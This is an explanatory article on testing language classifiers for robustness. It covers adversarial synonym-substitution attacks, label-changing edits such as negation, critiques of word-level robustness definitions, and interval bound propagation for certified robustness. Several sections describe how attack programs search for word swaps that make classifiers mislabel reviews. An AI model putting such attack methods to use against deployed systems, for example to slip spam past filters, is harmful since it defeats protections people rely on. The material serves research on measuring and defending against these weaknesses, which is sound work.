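# Testing language models for robustness beyond word substitutions

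## What a robustness test of a language model measures

A language model is a neural network that has learned patterns in text from a large collection of it. Some language models write text, while others classify it by picking one answer from a fixed list. A robustness test makes a controlled change to the text, called a perturbation, and checks whether the model's answer responds as it should. The main difficulty is deciding what the answer should be after the change, because some changes keep the right answer the same and others reverse it.

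Film reviews are standard material for such tests. A review classifier labels a sentence such as "the movie was good" as "positive" or "negative", and the correct label is the one a competent reader would give. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021), which supplies this example, describes a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the correct label and rejects texts to which the question does not apply, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto. An ordinary classifier cannot reject a text, so it would label even the recipe "positive" or "negative".

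A neural network computes on numbers, so it first replaces each word with a list of numbers called a vector. This mapping is called the embedding. In the small networks that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained, each vector holds 50 numbers, and "the movie was good" enters the network as four vectors. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "film" is close to the one for "movie". Unfortunately, "bad" may be close to "good" for the same reason, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out. The rest of the network turns the vectors into a score for each label, and the label with the higher score is the answer.

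Classifiers are usually judged by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test examples they label correctly. On SST-2, a collection of labelled phrases from film reviews, the small networks reached about 90 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Clean accuracy does not show how the networks arrive at their labels, since a program that only counted approving and disapproving words would also label many reviews correctly without accounting for how the words combine.

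### Four edits of one review

The word counter and a reader respond differently to edits of the running example. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the first three variants in the table. The sarcastic variant follows their description of sarcasm, in which a sentence sets up a premise and then violates it.

| Edit | Text | Original words kept | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the movie was good | 4 of 4 | positive |
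| Synonym | the film was good | 3 of 4 | positive |
| Negation | the movie was not good | 4 of 4, one added | negative |
| Paraphrase | an enjoyable thriller | 0 of 4 | positive |
| Sarcasm | the movie was so good that I left after ten minutes | 4 of 4, seven added | negative |

The synonym and the paraphrase are label-preserving edits, which means the correct answer stays the same. The paraphrase is loose, since it adds a genre, but it doesn't change the verdict on the film. The negation and the sarcastic remark are label-changing edits. Whether an edit changes the label doesn't depend on how much text it alters. The negation reverses the verdict even though it keeps every original word, and the paraphrase preserves the verdict without keeping any of them.

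A good classifier therefore has to keep its answer under some edits and change it under others, and a bad classifier can easily pass a test of only one of these abilities. For example, a program that answers "positive" to everything gets a perfect score on every label-preserving test of a positive review. The word counter does nearly as well on synonyms if its lists are long enough, but it calls "the movie was not good" positive because the sentence contains "good".

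*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) names the two ways of failing. A model is fickle when its answer changes although the correct label has not, and obstinate when its answer stays the same although the correct label has changed. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and one of the questions was about the difference between an analog and a digital system. When the researchers replaced "digital" with "digitized", BERT (a widely used language model from Google) wrongly stopped treating the pair as duplicates. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", BERT still called the pair duplicates, with 97.6 percent confidence.

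They also tested whether fixing one fault worsens the other, this time on natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained BERT while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then attacked it with synonym swaps and with antonym swaps. Compared with normal training, this method lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 36.6 to 10.6 percent but raised that of antonym attacks from 57.5 to 63.3 percent. Accuracy on unaltered examples changed by less than a point, so measuring it alone would have missed both effects.

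Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between distance and meaning. Training against synonym swaps teaches the model to give the same answer for all sentences close to the original, including some that mean something else. When they trained on both kinds of swap, pulling synonym versions together and pushing antonym versions apart, antonym attacks succeeded 34.3 percent of the time and synonym attacks 25.7 percent. Both rates were lower than with normal training, though the protection against synonym attacks was much weaker than after training on synonym swaps alone. The swaps sometimes fail to work as intended. Replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning, and an antonym may fall in a part of the sentence that has no bearing on the answer. Still, the effect is large enough that a good synonym score is hard to read as a sign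 of general robustness.

### A test borrowed from image recognition

Researchers' initial focus on synonyms came from work on pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixel values that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. On every network they studied, they found changes that people could hardly see. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues had started from the expectation that a small perturbation should not change the network's answer, because it cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

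*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input. Digital images, for example, often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the available range. The paper also explains why networks respond to such small changes anyway. Suppose that one unit of a network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With enough inputs, this rise can be large even though no single input has moved by more than ε.

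Pictures are unusually well suited to robustness tests. An altered picture looks the same to a person, so nobody has to check whether its label still holds, and any change in the model's answer counts as a mistake. Pixel values also vary continuously, so the search can use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most.

Text has no direct equivalent. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey, names two obstacles: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and a search cannot compute a gradient with respect to words because they are discrete. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) adds that readers can perceive every change to a text, and that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning.

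The workaround was word substitution, which replaces words one for one with similar words and leaves the sentence structure alone. In the procedure of Alzantot and colleagues, a program picks a word in a review and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that an earlier method had adjusted to bring synonyms together. A language model removes candidates that do not fit the context. From the rest, the program chooses the word that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. It repeats this over a population of altered reviews, recombining the most damaging ones, until the classifier's label changes or the program reaches its limit of a fifth of the words. Changing "terrible acting" to "horrific acting", along with a few similar swaps, made the classifier label a negative review as positive. The classifier was 90 percent accurate on unaltered reviews, and the search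 succeeded on 97 percent of the reviews it attacked.

Unlike researchers who alter pictures, Alzantot and colleagues had to check by hand that their changes preserved the original label. They showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 percent of the responses matched the original label. That is high enough to show that most of the classifier's failures were real errors. About one response in thirteen disagreed with the label, and some of these may reflect ordinary disagreement about reviews. The volunteers also rated how different the altered texts were from the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, although it is closer to the middle of the scale than to the "very similar" end.

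A model is robust at the word level if it keeps the same answer under every allowed word substitution, or under every small shift of the word vectors, which is closer to the pixel test. Searching for harmful substitutions gives an upper bound on this robustness, called accuracy under attack, and a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, called certified accuracy. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) also describes character-level attacks, which insert, delete or swap letters and which a spell-checker can easily detect, and sentence-level attacks, which add a whole sentence or paraphrase an existing one. Most of these attacks try to preserve the correct label, so they test whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, and reveal little about whether it keeps its answer when it should change.

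### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

The evidence on robustness covers two kinds of system. The older kind is a fine-tuned classifier. Its builders take a model already trained on a large amount of general text, add a small output layer with one score per label, and continue training on thousands of labelled examples of the task. The newer kind is a general model that receives a written instruction (a prompt), for example to read a review and reply "positive" or "negative". The prompt may include a few solved examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"), but the model's weights do not change.

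Fine-tuned models can still match prompted general models on some text classification tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches on film reviews, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both since overtaken by newer ones). On the short phrases of SST-2, fine-tuned BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.49 percent. GPT-4o reached 87.00 percent without examples in the prompt and 90.46 with them, and Claude reached 91.80 and 94.45. On the longer IMDB reviews, both general models scored above 96 percent, while the best fine-tuned model scored 94.84. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that a million SST-2 requests would cost about $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude when its prompts include examples, at practically the same accuracy.

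Other comparisons are also mixed. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that, over 32 datasets in eight languages, prompting without examples beats task-specific fine-tuning for sentiment, while fine-tuning on a few examples wins on the other tasks. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models match or beat fine-tuned ones on sentiment, but most of them do worse on genre and topic. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (2025) finds that fine-tuned models do better on tasks that depend on recognisable patterns in the text, even when the text is perturbed. Results about fine-tuned classifiers therefore still matter, but a weakness found in one kind of system needs to be tested for again in the other.

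A researcher can usually inspect a fine-tuned classifier's word vectors and its exact score for each label, and can shift the vectors directly. A commercial general model typically returns only text, but its prompt has more parts to perturb, including the wording of the question, the layout and the blank space around it.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) perturbed popular benchmarks and counted an edit as semantics-preserving if it neither changed the expected answer nor removed information needed to reach it. They took the most harmful edit in each group and averaged the loss in accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, spacing changes and other word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered Claude's accuracy by only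 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suspect that machine paraphrases may standardise the language and so make some questions easier, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

Average losses of this kind can hide a good deal, because an edit may break some answers and accidentally repair others. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 perturbations from IBM Research, gives an early result from a larger study in progress: swapping easily confused words left the average accuracy of every tested model almost unchanged, yet around fifty answers changed on each. Romanou and colleagues deal with the problem by splitting the variation in correctness into two parts:

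total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when a model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. For some models the second part made up as much as half of the total, but each prompt ran only once, so that figure also includes any randomness in the model's answers.

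Labels such as "semantics-preserving" also need checking. In Tran's study, a separate language model compared texts before and after perturbation and judged that all the formatting edits kept the meaning, but only 74 percent of the word-level edits did. Even an edit that keeps the meaning tests only whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. The criterion in *Brittlebench* excludes changing "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good", because the expected answer changes.

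Researchers study the wider range of edits in several ways. Some prove mathematically that no allowed substitution can change a model's answer. Others fill sentence templates from word lists, or retrain models to see whether one kind of robustness leads to another. Some test models on sarcastic and mixed reviews that people wrote, questions paired with their negations, and benchmarks that language models have rewritten. Others check the tests themselves for chance variation, faulty scoring and wrong labels.

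## The argument that word-level robustness leaves out most of language

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that the test borrowed from image recognition has made research on robust text classifiers too narrow. They formalize the existing definitions of robustness, criticize them and propose their own.

### The two word-level definitions

Suppose a text has *l* words and the embedding turns each word into *d* numbers. The whole text is then a single point x in a space of *l* × *d* dimensions. "The movie was good", with 50 numbers per word, is a point in 200 dimensions. All the points within a distance ε of it form a ball:

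Ball_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε}

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two points, which researchers can measure in several ways. If f(x) is the model's answer at x, the model has local continuous robustness there when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ball_ε(x)

"Local" means the property concerns one text. "Continuous" means it covers every point in the ball, including points that correspond to no text.

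Local discrete robustness requires f(x′) = f(x) only when x′ is a real text in the ball, meaning that every word vector in x′ belongs to a word in the vocabulary. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness because it covers every point in the ball, including the real texts. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can give the same answer on every real text in the ball and a different one somewhere between them.

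Both definitions compare the model's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the correct one. A program that answers "positive" to everything is therefore perfectly robust at any ε. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by counting a model as robust on an example only if it labels every allowed version correctly. This definition agrees with the earlier two when the model's original answer is correct and no allowed edit changes the correct label. Whether real substitution lists meet the second condition matters a great deal.

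### Three objections to the ball

To illustrate the objections, suppose the vector for "bad" is 0.5 away from the vector for "good", the vector for "nice" is 0.6 away from it, and no other word in the vocabulary is within 0.6 of any word in the sentence.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska first object that almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word, because the vocabulary is finite and the ball contains infinitely many points. If the model gives a wrong answer at one of these points, the provably safe region must stop short of it, even if the model handles all the real words farther out correctly. They conclude that continuous robustness is in general an ill-posed property for language.

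That conclusion seems too strong. The meaningless points can make a proof harder to obtain, but a proof that covers the whole ball still holds for the real words inside it, because continuous robustness implies discrete robustness. A more serious problem is that a proof may cover no real sentence except the original, as with the ball of radius 0.2 in the example. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) prove properties of sentence classifiers and report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. They treat this as part of the embedding gap, a wider mismatch between regions of vector space and the sentences those regions are supposed to represent.

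Another objection is that word substitutions cannot produce paraphrases that change the sentence's structure. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" also handles "the film was good" and "the film was nice", but it may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". Increasing ε doesn't help, because the ball as defined contains only texts with the same number of words as the original. "An enjoyable thriller" has three words, so it is a point in a different space, one with 150 dimensions. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska connect the problem with Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up most of any text while many others each appear rarely. Unusual words and constructions are individually rare but common taken together, so a test that always keeps the original sentence structure misses a lot of ordinary language.

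The remaining objection is that the ball can contain words that change the label, since "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours. With the invented distances, a ball large enough to include "nice" also includes "bad", and a robust model must then call "the movie was bad" positive. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska warn that this could be disastrous when developers train a sentiment classifier for robustness.

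Chen and colleagues state the general condition for this failure. It arises when some harmless edit lies further from the original than some label-changing edit:

distance(original, harmless edit) > distance(original, label-changing edit)

When a label-changing edit is closer to the original text than a harmless one, no radius is right, because any ball that includes the harmless edit also includes the label-changing one. The paper's results fit this account. Training BERT on synonym swaps made antonym attacks more successful, and the effect was larger for RoBERTa, a closely related model. For RoBERTa, the training lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 30.9 to 10.0 percent but raised that of antonym attacks from 55.9 to 67.2 percent. The paper describes the "synonyms" used in training as nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors with no special treatment of opposites.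 Some of the swaps may therefore have been antonyms, in which case part of the damage came from a faulty word list rather than from robustness training itself.

### Rules, an oracle and an average

The proposed replacement relies on the oracle, a hypothetical judge that is never wrong and can reject a text. A linguistic rule R takes a text s and a task T and produces a set S′ of new texts that show a chosen phenomenon. The rule can add, remove or replace any number of words. The only restriction is that the oracle must not reject the original text or any of the new ones.

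La Malfa and Kwiatkowska illustrate this with "shallow negation", a rule that can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". The rule cannot produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", because they exclude nested negations.

Let p be the model's performance on the task in general and p′ its performance on the texts in S′. The model has local semantic robustness for the rule R and the text s if

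average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance that the tester chooses. Take a classifier that is right on 90 percent of ordinary reviews, so p = 0.90, and set τ = 0.05. It then has to reach at least 0.85 on the negated reviews. If it scores 0.40, it misses the threshold by 0.45 and is not robust to negation. The global version of the definition extends the requirement from one text to a whole test set. In practice this means comparing accuracy on ordinary test reviews with accuracy on reviews that contain the phenomenon.

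Robustness here means answering correctly, even when an edit changes the correct label. A model that switches to "negative" for "the movie was not good" is correct under this definition. The older definitions require f(x′) = f(x), which would count the same switch as a failure, so they cannot use label-changing edits.

In their new definition, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska put p on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, but their sentiment example uses plain accuracy. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time, so the natural conversion is 2 × accuracy − 1. The classifier above would then have p = 0.80, and its score on negated reviews would be −0.20, which is off their scale. A negative score means that the model does worse than guessing, as one would expect if it mostly ignored the word "not". The conversion also changes the tolerance, since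 0.05 on this scale is only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Reports of semantic robustness therefore have to state which scale they use.

They also describe a two-sided version, called bounded invariance, in which the average must lie between p − τ and p + τ. They call the one-sided condition stronger, but it is logically weaker, because every model that meets the two-sided condition also meets the one-sided one. A model that scores 0.90 on ordinary reviews and 0.97 on negated ones meets only the one-sided condition. They presumably mean that it is better to allow a model to improve, which is reasonable.

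A larger difficulty is that nobody has an oracle. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska accept this and suggest two substitutes. Researchers can write sentence templates whose correct labels they know in advance, or they can have a language model propose rewrites and ask people to check them. Either way, the result is only as reliable as the labels. The oracle would also guarantee less than they claim. They write that its ability to reject texts ensures that a rewrite has preserved the meaning with respect to the task, but it rejects only texts to which the task does not apply. "The movie was not good" would pass as a rewrite of a positive review because it is still a verdict on a film. Read literally, the definition even allows a rule that replaces each review with an unrelated one. The definition therefore works only if researchers choose a sensible rule, and it gives no guidance on how to choose one.

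### More kinds of edit, a weaker requirement

Word-level robustness covers few kinds of edit but allows no errors among them. Semantic robustness covers any edit that someone can express as a rule, but it requires only good average performance. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska emphasize the wider coverage and say little about the less strict requirement.

The loss can be large because texts have so many versions. Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word of a review with a similar one, and for IMDB film reviews the median number of possible versions is 10³¹. A model that got all but one in a million of them right would have an almost perfect average but still be wrong on about 10²⁵ versions of a single review, and an attacker needs only one. An average is a sensible measure when the people making the edits aren't trying to fool the model, but a high average offers little protection in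 a task such as spam detection, where senders look for wordings that get through.

An average also depends on how the tester samples the rewrites, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose nine in ten negated sentences use a plain "not" and the rest use "it is false that". A model that handles "not" but fails on every "it is false that" sentence scores about 90 percent. If the two forms were equally common, the same model would score about 50 percent for the same rule.

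The requirement is also relative. A program that always answers "positive" is right on half of a balanced set of ordinary reviews and half of a balanced set of negated ones. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so it counts as robust to negation when the tester pools the reviews in this way. The older definitions have the same flaw. Testers can address it by reporting p together with the drop.

On the other hand, averages are less sensitive to mistakes in the test. If 3 percent of the rewrites carry the wrong label, a perfect model would score 0.97 and still pass with τ = 0.05. Under a worst-case requirement, a single mislabelled rewrite would make it fail.

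Some applications must meet a strict requirement under many kinds of edit. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must by law admit to being a machine when someone asks. People can ask in a nearly unlimited number of ways, including "Aren't you a chatbot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", and missing even one could have legal consequences for the designers. Neither a high average score over rewordings nor a guarantee that covers only synonyms would show that the chatbot always complies.

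La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's proof shows that local discrete robustness is a special case of local semantic robustness, and their introduction describes it that way too. The proof describes a rule that replaces each word with its neighbours in the embedding, so word substitution becomes one linguistic rule among many. The wording of their formal proposition is misleading, however. It states that semantic robustness "can be reduced to" discrete robustness, which, read literally, would mean that the semantic notion adds nothing to the discrete one.

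Even this holds only under conditions that follow from the definitions but that the proof does not mention. An average becomes a worst-case requirement only if p = 1, τ = 0 and every version has some weight. The ball must also contain no label-changing words. If "bad" is in the ball, discrete robustness requires the answer "positive" for "the movie was bad" and semantic robustness rewards the answer "negative", so no model can satisfy both. The proposition's further claim that no rule can reproduce continuous robustness is sound, because rules produce texts and almost no point in the ball corresponds to a text.

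### Is word-level robustness at least necessary?

Researchers who prove robustness to word substitutions don't claim that it amounts to understanding. Jia and colleagues call it a "necessary (but not sufficient)" property of models that truly understand language, and they hope their work will lead to robustness against a wider range of edits. This answers much of the criticism. A classifier that changes its prediction when "found" becomes "discovered" has a real fault that should be fixed, even though models have more to learn than synonyms.

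However, the claim of necessity, and therefore the reply, depends on the word lists allowing only substitutions that keep the correct label. If even one substitution changes the label, a model that labels everything correctly will fail the test, and a model that passes must be wrong somewhere.

Jia and colleagues start from the eight-neighbour lists of Alzantot and colleagues, which also have a distance limit. Those lists come from a "counter-fitted" embedding, which has been adjusted to keep antonyms far apart, and the classifier uses different vectors. The objection about "good" and "bad" therefore applies mainly to balls drawn in a model's own embedding, and much less to lists of this kind.

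Small differences between neighbouring words in Jia and colleagues' lists still add up quickly. They considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would make a model robust automatically. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would have merged 19,122 into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because a chain of similar words can connect opposites. For a related reason, they define the allowed substitutes relative to the original sentence and forbid replacing the same word twice.

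Whether a swap is harmless also depends on the task, so a list of swaps that is safe for film reviews may be unsafe for inference. Jia and colleagues give "best" and "better" as an example of a swap that preserves a review's sentiment, but Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked what such lists contain. They took words that an attack program had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the counter-fitted embedding. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the article, according to the dictionary database WordNet. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. None were antonyms, and the other 27.22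 fell outside these groups. Taking synonyms straight from WordNet did not solve the problem, because the attack program did not check which sense of a word the writer meant. "Recommend" can mean "urge", for example, but not in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 replacements in that experiment, 75.4 percent used the wrong sense.

These figures don't show that most substitutions change the correct label. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the 27 other words, and an article about football remains a sports article after some odd replacements. Lists of eight neighbours with a distance limit should also contain a smaller share of unsuitable words than lists of 30. But the usual safeguards are weak. Many attack programs keep a replacement if a second network scores the new sentence's similarity to the old one above a threshold, often about 0.85 out of 1 or lower. Chiang and Lee found that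 sentences with antonyms scored almost as high as sentences with synonyms, and that even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.8 or more.

Studies using human judgements disagree sharply about how well the altered texts preserve meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the attack program TextFooler, reports that judges rated the similarity of altered sentences to the originals at an average of 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for inference, where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four attacks and concluded that 96 to 99 percent of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning.

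Part of the gap probably comes from what the judges looked at. For TextFooler they compared whole sentences, which can seem similar overall despite an odd word. Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word swaps, then calculated how likely it was that all the swaps in a text were acceptable. That standard gets harder to meet with each swap and is stricter than robustness requires, since a text can shift in meaning and keep its label. The claim of necessity depends on the label, which volunteers who read the altered reviews of Alzantot and colleagues usually confirmed. Proofs that cover every combination of swaps on a list are more vulnerable to bad swaps than single attacks are, because they require the model to keep its original answer even for any combinations that change the correct label.

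### What later work took from the argument

Later researchers accepted the criticism of word-level robustness more readily than they adopted the formula. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, calls attacks within a ball in embedding space "of questionable merit" because they need not preserve meaning. It instead measures how far the model's internal representation of a sentence's structure moves when researchers edit the sentence without changing its syntax. The representation counts as robust if it moves by no more than ε. Casadio and colleagues still use proofs, but they build their regions around a sentence and machine-generated rewrites of it, which covers a wider range of edits while keeping the strict requirement.

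Recent definitions for general language models mix the two traditions. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, accepts either "consistent results" or a smaller drop in performance as a sign of robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, requires consistent outputs when the core meaning stays the same, and counts paraphrases and changes of sentence structure among the variations. *LANTERN* (2026) tests whether models keep choosing the right answer from a fixed set. It assumes that the edits preserve meaning, so performance should drop only minimally. These definitions cover much more than synonyms but leave out edits that change the label, such as negation.

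*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) does include them, under the name "selective" robustness. It describes a test of six models, all since overtaken, from the GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 families on 50 programming problems. One kind of edit deleted a tenth of the prompt at each step, and another swapped a single word the task depended on. With the problem's original name still in the prompt, the models passed 85 percent of the time on average despite the deletions, but they adapted to the swapped word only 54 percent of the time. Replacing the name with a neutral word lowered pass rates by 15 to 21 percentage points, which suggests that some of the apparent robustness came from recognising a familiar problem rather than reading the prompt.

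## Mathematical proof: interval bound propagation for word substitutions

Researchers can sometimes prove that word substitutions will never change a classifier's answer. An attack program cannot prove this, because if it finds no harmful substitution, a longer search still might, and a typical film review has far too many versions to try them all.

In 2019 two groups avoided this problem with interval bound propagation (IBP), which other researchers had already used on image classifiers. IBP computes a guaranteed lower and upper limit for every value in a network, layer by layer, for a set of inputs at once. If the worst final score within these limits still gives the right answer, no input in the set can change that answer. IBP never certifies a network that isn't robust, but it can fail to certify one that is, because the limits may be wider than necessary.

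The networks in these experiments were small even for their time, and the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks.

### From a word list to a box

Jia and colleagues start with a list of allowed substitutes for each word, including the word itself. For each coordinate of the word vectors, they take the smallest and the largest value on the list:

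ℓ_j = smallest j-th number among the allowed words

u_j = largest j-th number among the allowed words

These limits define the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vector of every allowed word. Suppose "good" can be replaced by "nice" or "fine", and each vector has only two numbers. With the invented vectors good (1.0, 0.2), nice (0.8, 0.4) and fine (0.6, 0.1), the first number runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4, so the box is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.1, 0.4].

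A longer text has one box per word, and together the boxes contain every combination of substitutes, so IBP does not have to check each combination separately. A 100-word review with nine options for each word has 9¹⁰⁰ versions but only 100 boxes.

The box is built from a list of real words, so it always contains all of them, while a small ball around the original vector may miss some. Like the ball, the box contains points that are not the vector of any word. The corner (0.6, 0.4), for example, combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "nice".

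### Passing the box through a network

Most layers of a neural network multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine. For weights *a* and constant *b*, IBP computes the centre μ and the radius r of the output interval:

μ = a · (ℓ + u)/2 + b

r = |a| · (u − ℓ)/2

The output then lies between μ − r and μ + r. The centre of the box goes through the layer like any other input. The radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, because a negative weight reverses the direction of a change without making it smaller.

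Take a network whose first layer computes two values:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5·x1)

ReLU is a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The example box is centred at (0.8, 0.25), with radii of 0.2 and 0.15. For x1 − x2, the centre is 0.55 and the radius is 0.35, so the interval is [0.2, 0.9]. For x2 − 0.5·x1, the centre is −0.15 and the radius is 0.25, so the interval is [−0.4, 0.1].

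ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. This gives [0.2, 0.9] for h1 and [0, 0.1] for h2.

The final score is h1 − h2, and a score above zero means "positive". The lowest score these limits allow is the lower limit of h1 minus the upper limit of h2, or 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Because this is above zero, IBP certifies the answer "positive" for all three words. The limit is cautious, since the lowest score of any actual word is 0.4, for "nice".

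If the score is h1 − 3·h2 instead, the lower limit becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and certification fails, even though all three words still score above zero. Their scores haven't changed, because h2 is zero for each of them.

| Point | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | h1 − 3·h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| nice (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| fine (0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
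| corner (0.6, 0.4), no word | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower limit from IBP | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The corner (0.6, 0.4) causes the failure. The network really would answer "negative" there, but no allowed word has that vector.

The last column of the table shows a different kind of slack. The lowest value of the score h1 + h2 in the box is 0.3, but IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2. IBP does not track which values occur together, so it adds the lowest h1 to the lowest h2 even though no single point in the box produces both. This slack can build up across the layers of a deep network. Methods based on convex relaxation bound the values with linear functions and typically get tighter limits, while IBP is more general, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness.

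Simple networks need only affine layers and ReLU, but many language classifiers of the time also multiplied computed values. An LSTM, for example, processes a text word by word and multiplies its memory by "gates" that determine how much of it to keep. Jia and colleagues derived bounds for these products. A product reaches its extremes when both factors are at an end of their intervals, so it is enough to compute the four products of endpoints and take the smallest and largest. If one factor lies in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies in [−4, 8].

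They also covered softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. Networks with attention use it to decide how much weight each word gets. The share of word c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

largest share of c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(ℓ_j) over the other words)

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest share. For two words with scores in [1, 2] and [0, 1], the first word's share lies between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second's between 0.12 and 0.50. IBP again treats dependent quantities as independent, so the two upper limits add up to 1.38, although the shares always add up to one.

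### Training a network that IBP can certify

IBP is nearly useless on a normally trained network. For one such network, a convolutional network that combines the vectors of neighbouring words in a small sliding window, Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1 percent of film reviews. They therefore built the limits into the training.

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss depends on the final score in a simple way, so the limits on the score also give an upper limit on the loss. Jia and colleagues minimized a mixture of the two:

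(1 − κ) × normal loss + κ × worst-case loss

With κ = 0, this is normal training. All the film review networks were trained with κ = 0.8. The worst-case term rewards weights that give the right answer throughout the box and weights that make the IBP limits tight.

Training is hard to optimize when it starts with the full box, so the box grows during training. A factor ε, which rises from 0 to 1, scales the distance from the original word to each side of the box. In the example, if the original word is "good" and ε = 0.5, the box is [0.8, 1.0] × [0.15, 0.3]. The lower limit of h1 − 3·h2 is then 0.5, so a network that fails on the full box passes on the half-size one. When Jia and colleagues used the full box from the start, certified accuracy on their development reviews fell from 72.5 to 67.6 percent for the convolutional network and from 62.5 to 43.7 percent for the LSTM. Holding κ constant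 gave slightly better results than raising it gradually.

The position of the box in the network matters even more. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the standard GloVe word vectors and the rest of the network. This layer transforms each word separately, and they draw the box around the transformed vectors. Suppose h1 and h2 in the example are the outputs of such a layer. The three words become (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the box around them is a line from 0.4 to 0.8, without the troublesome corner. The lower limit of h1 − 3·h2 is now 0.4, which is exact. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2 percent certified accuracy.

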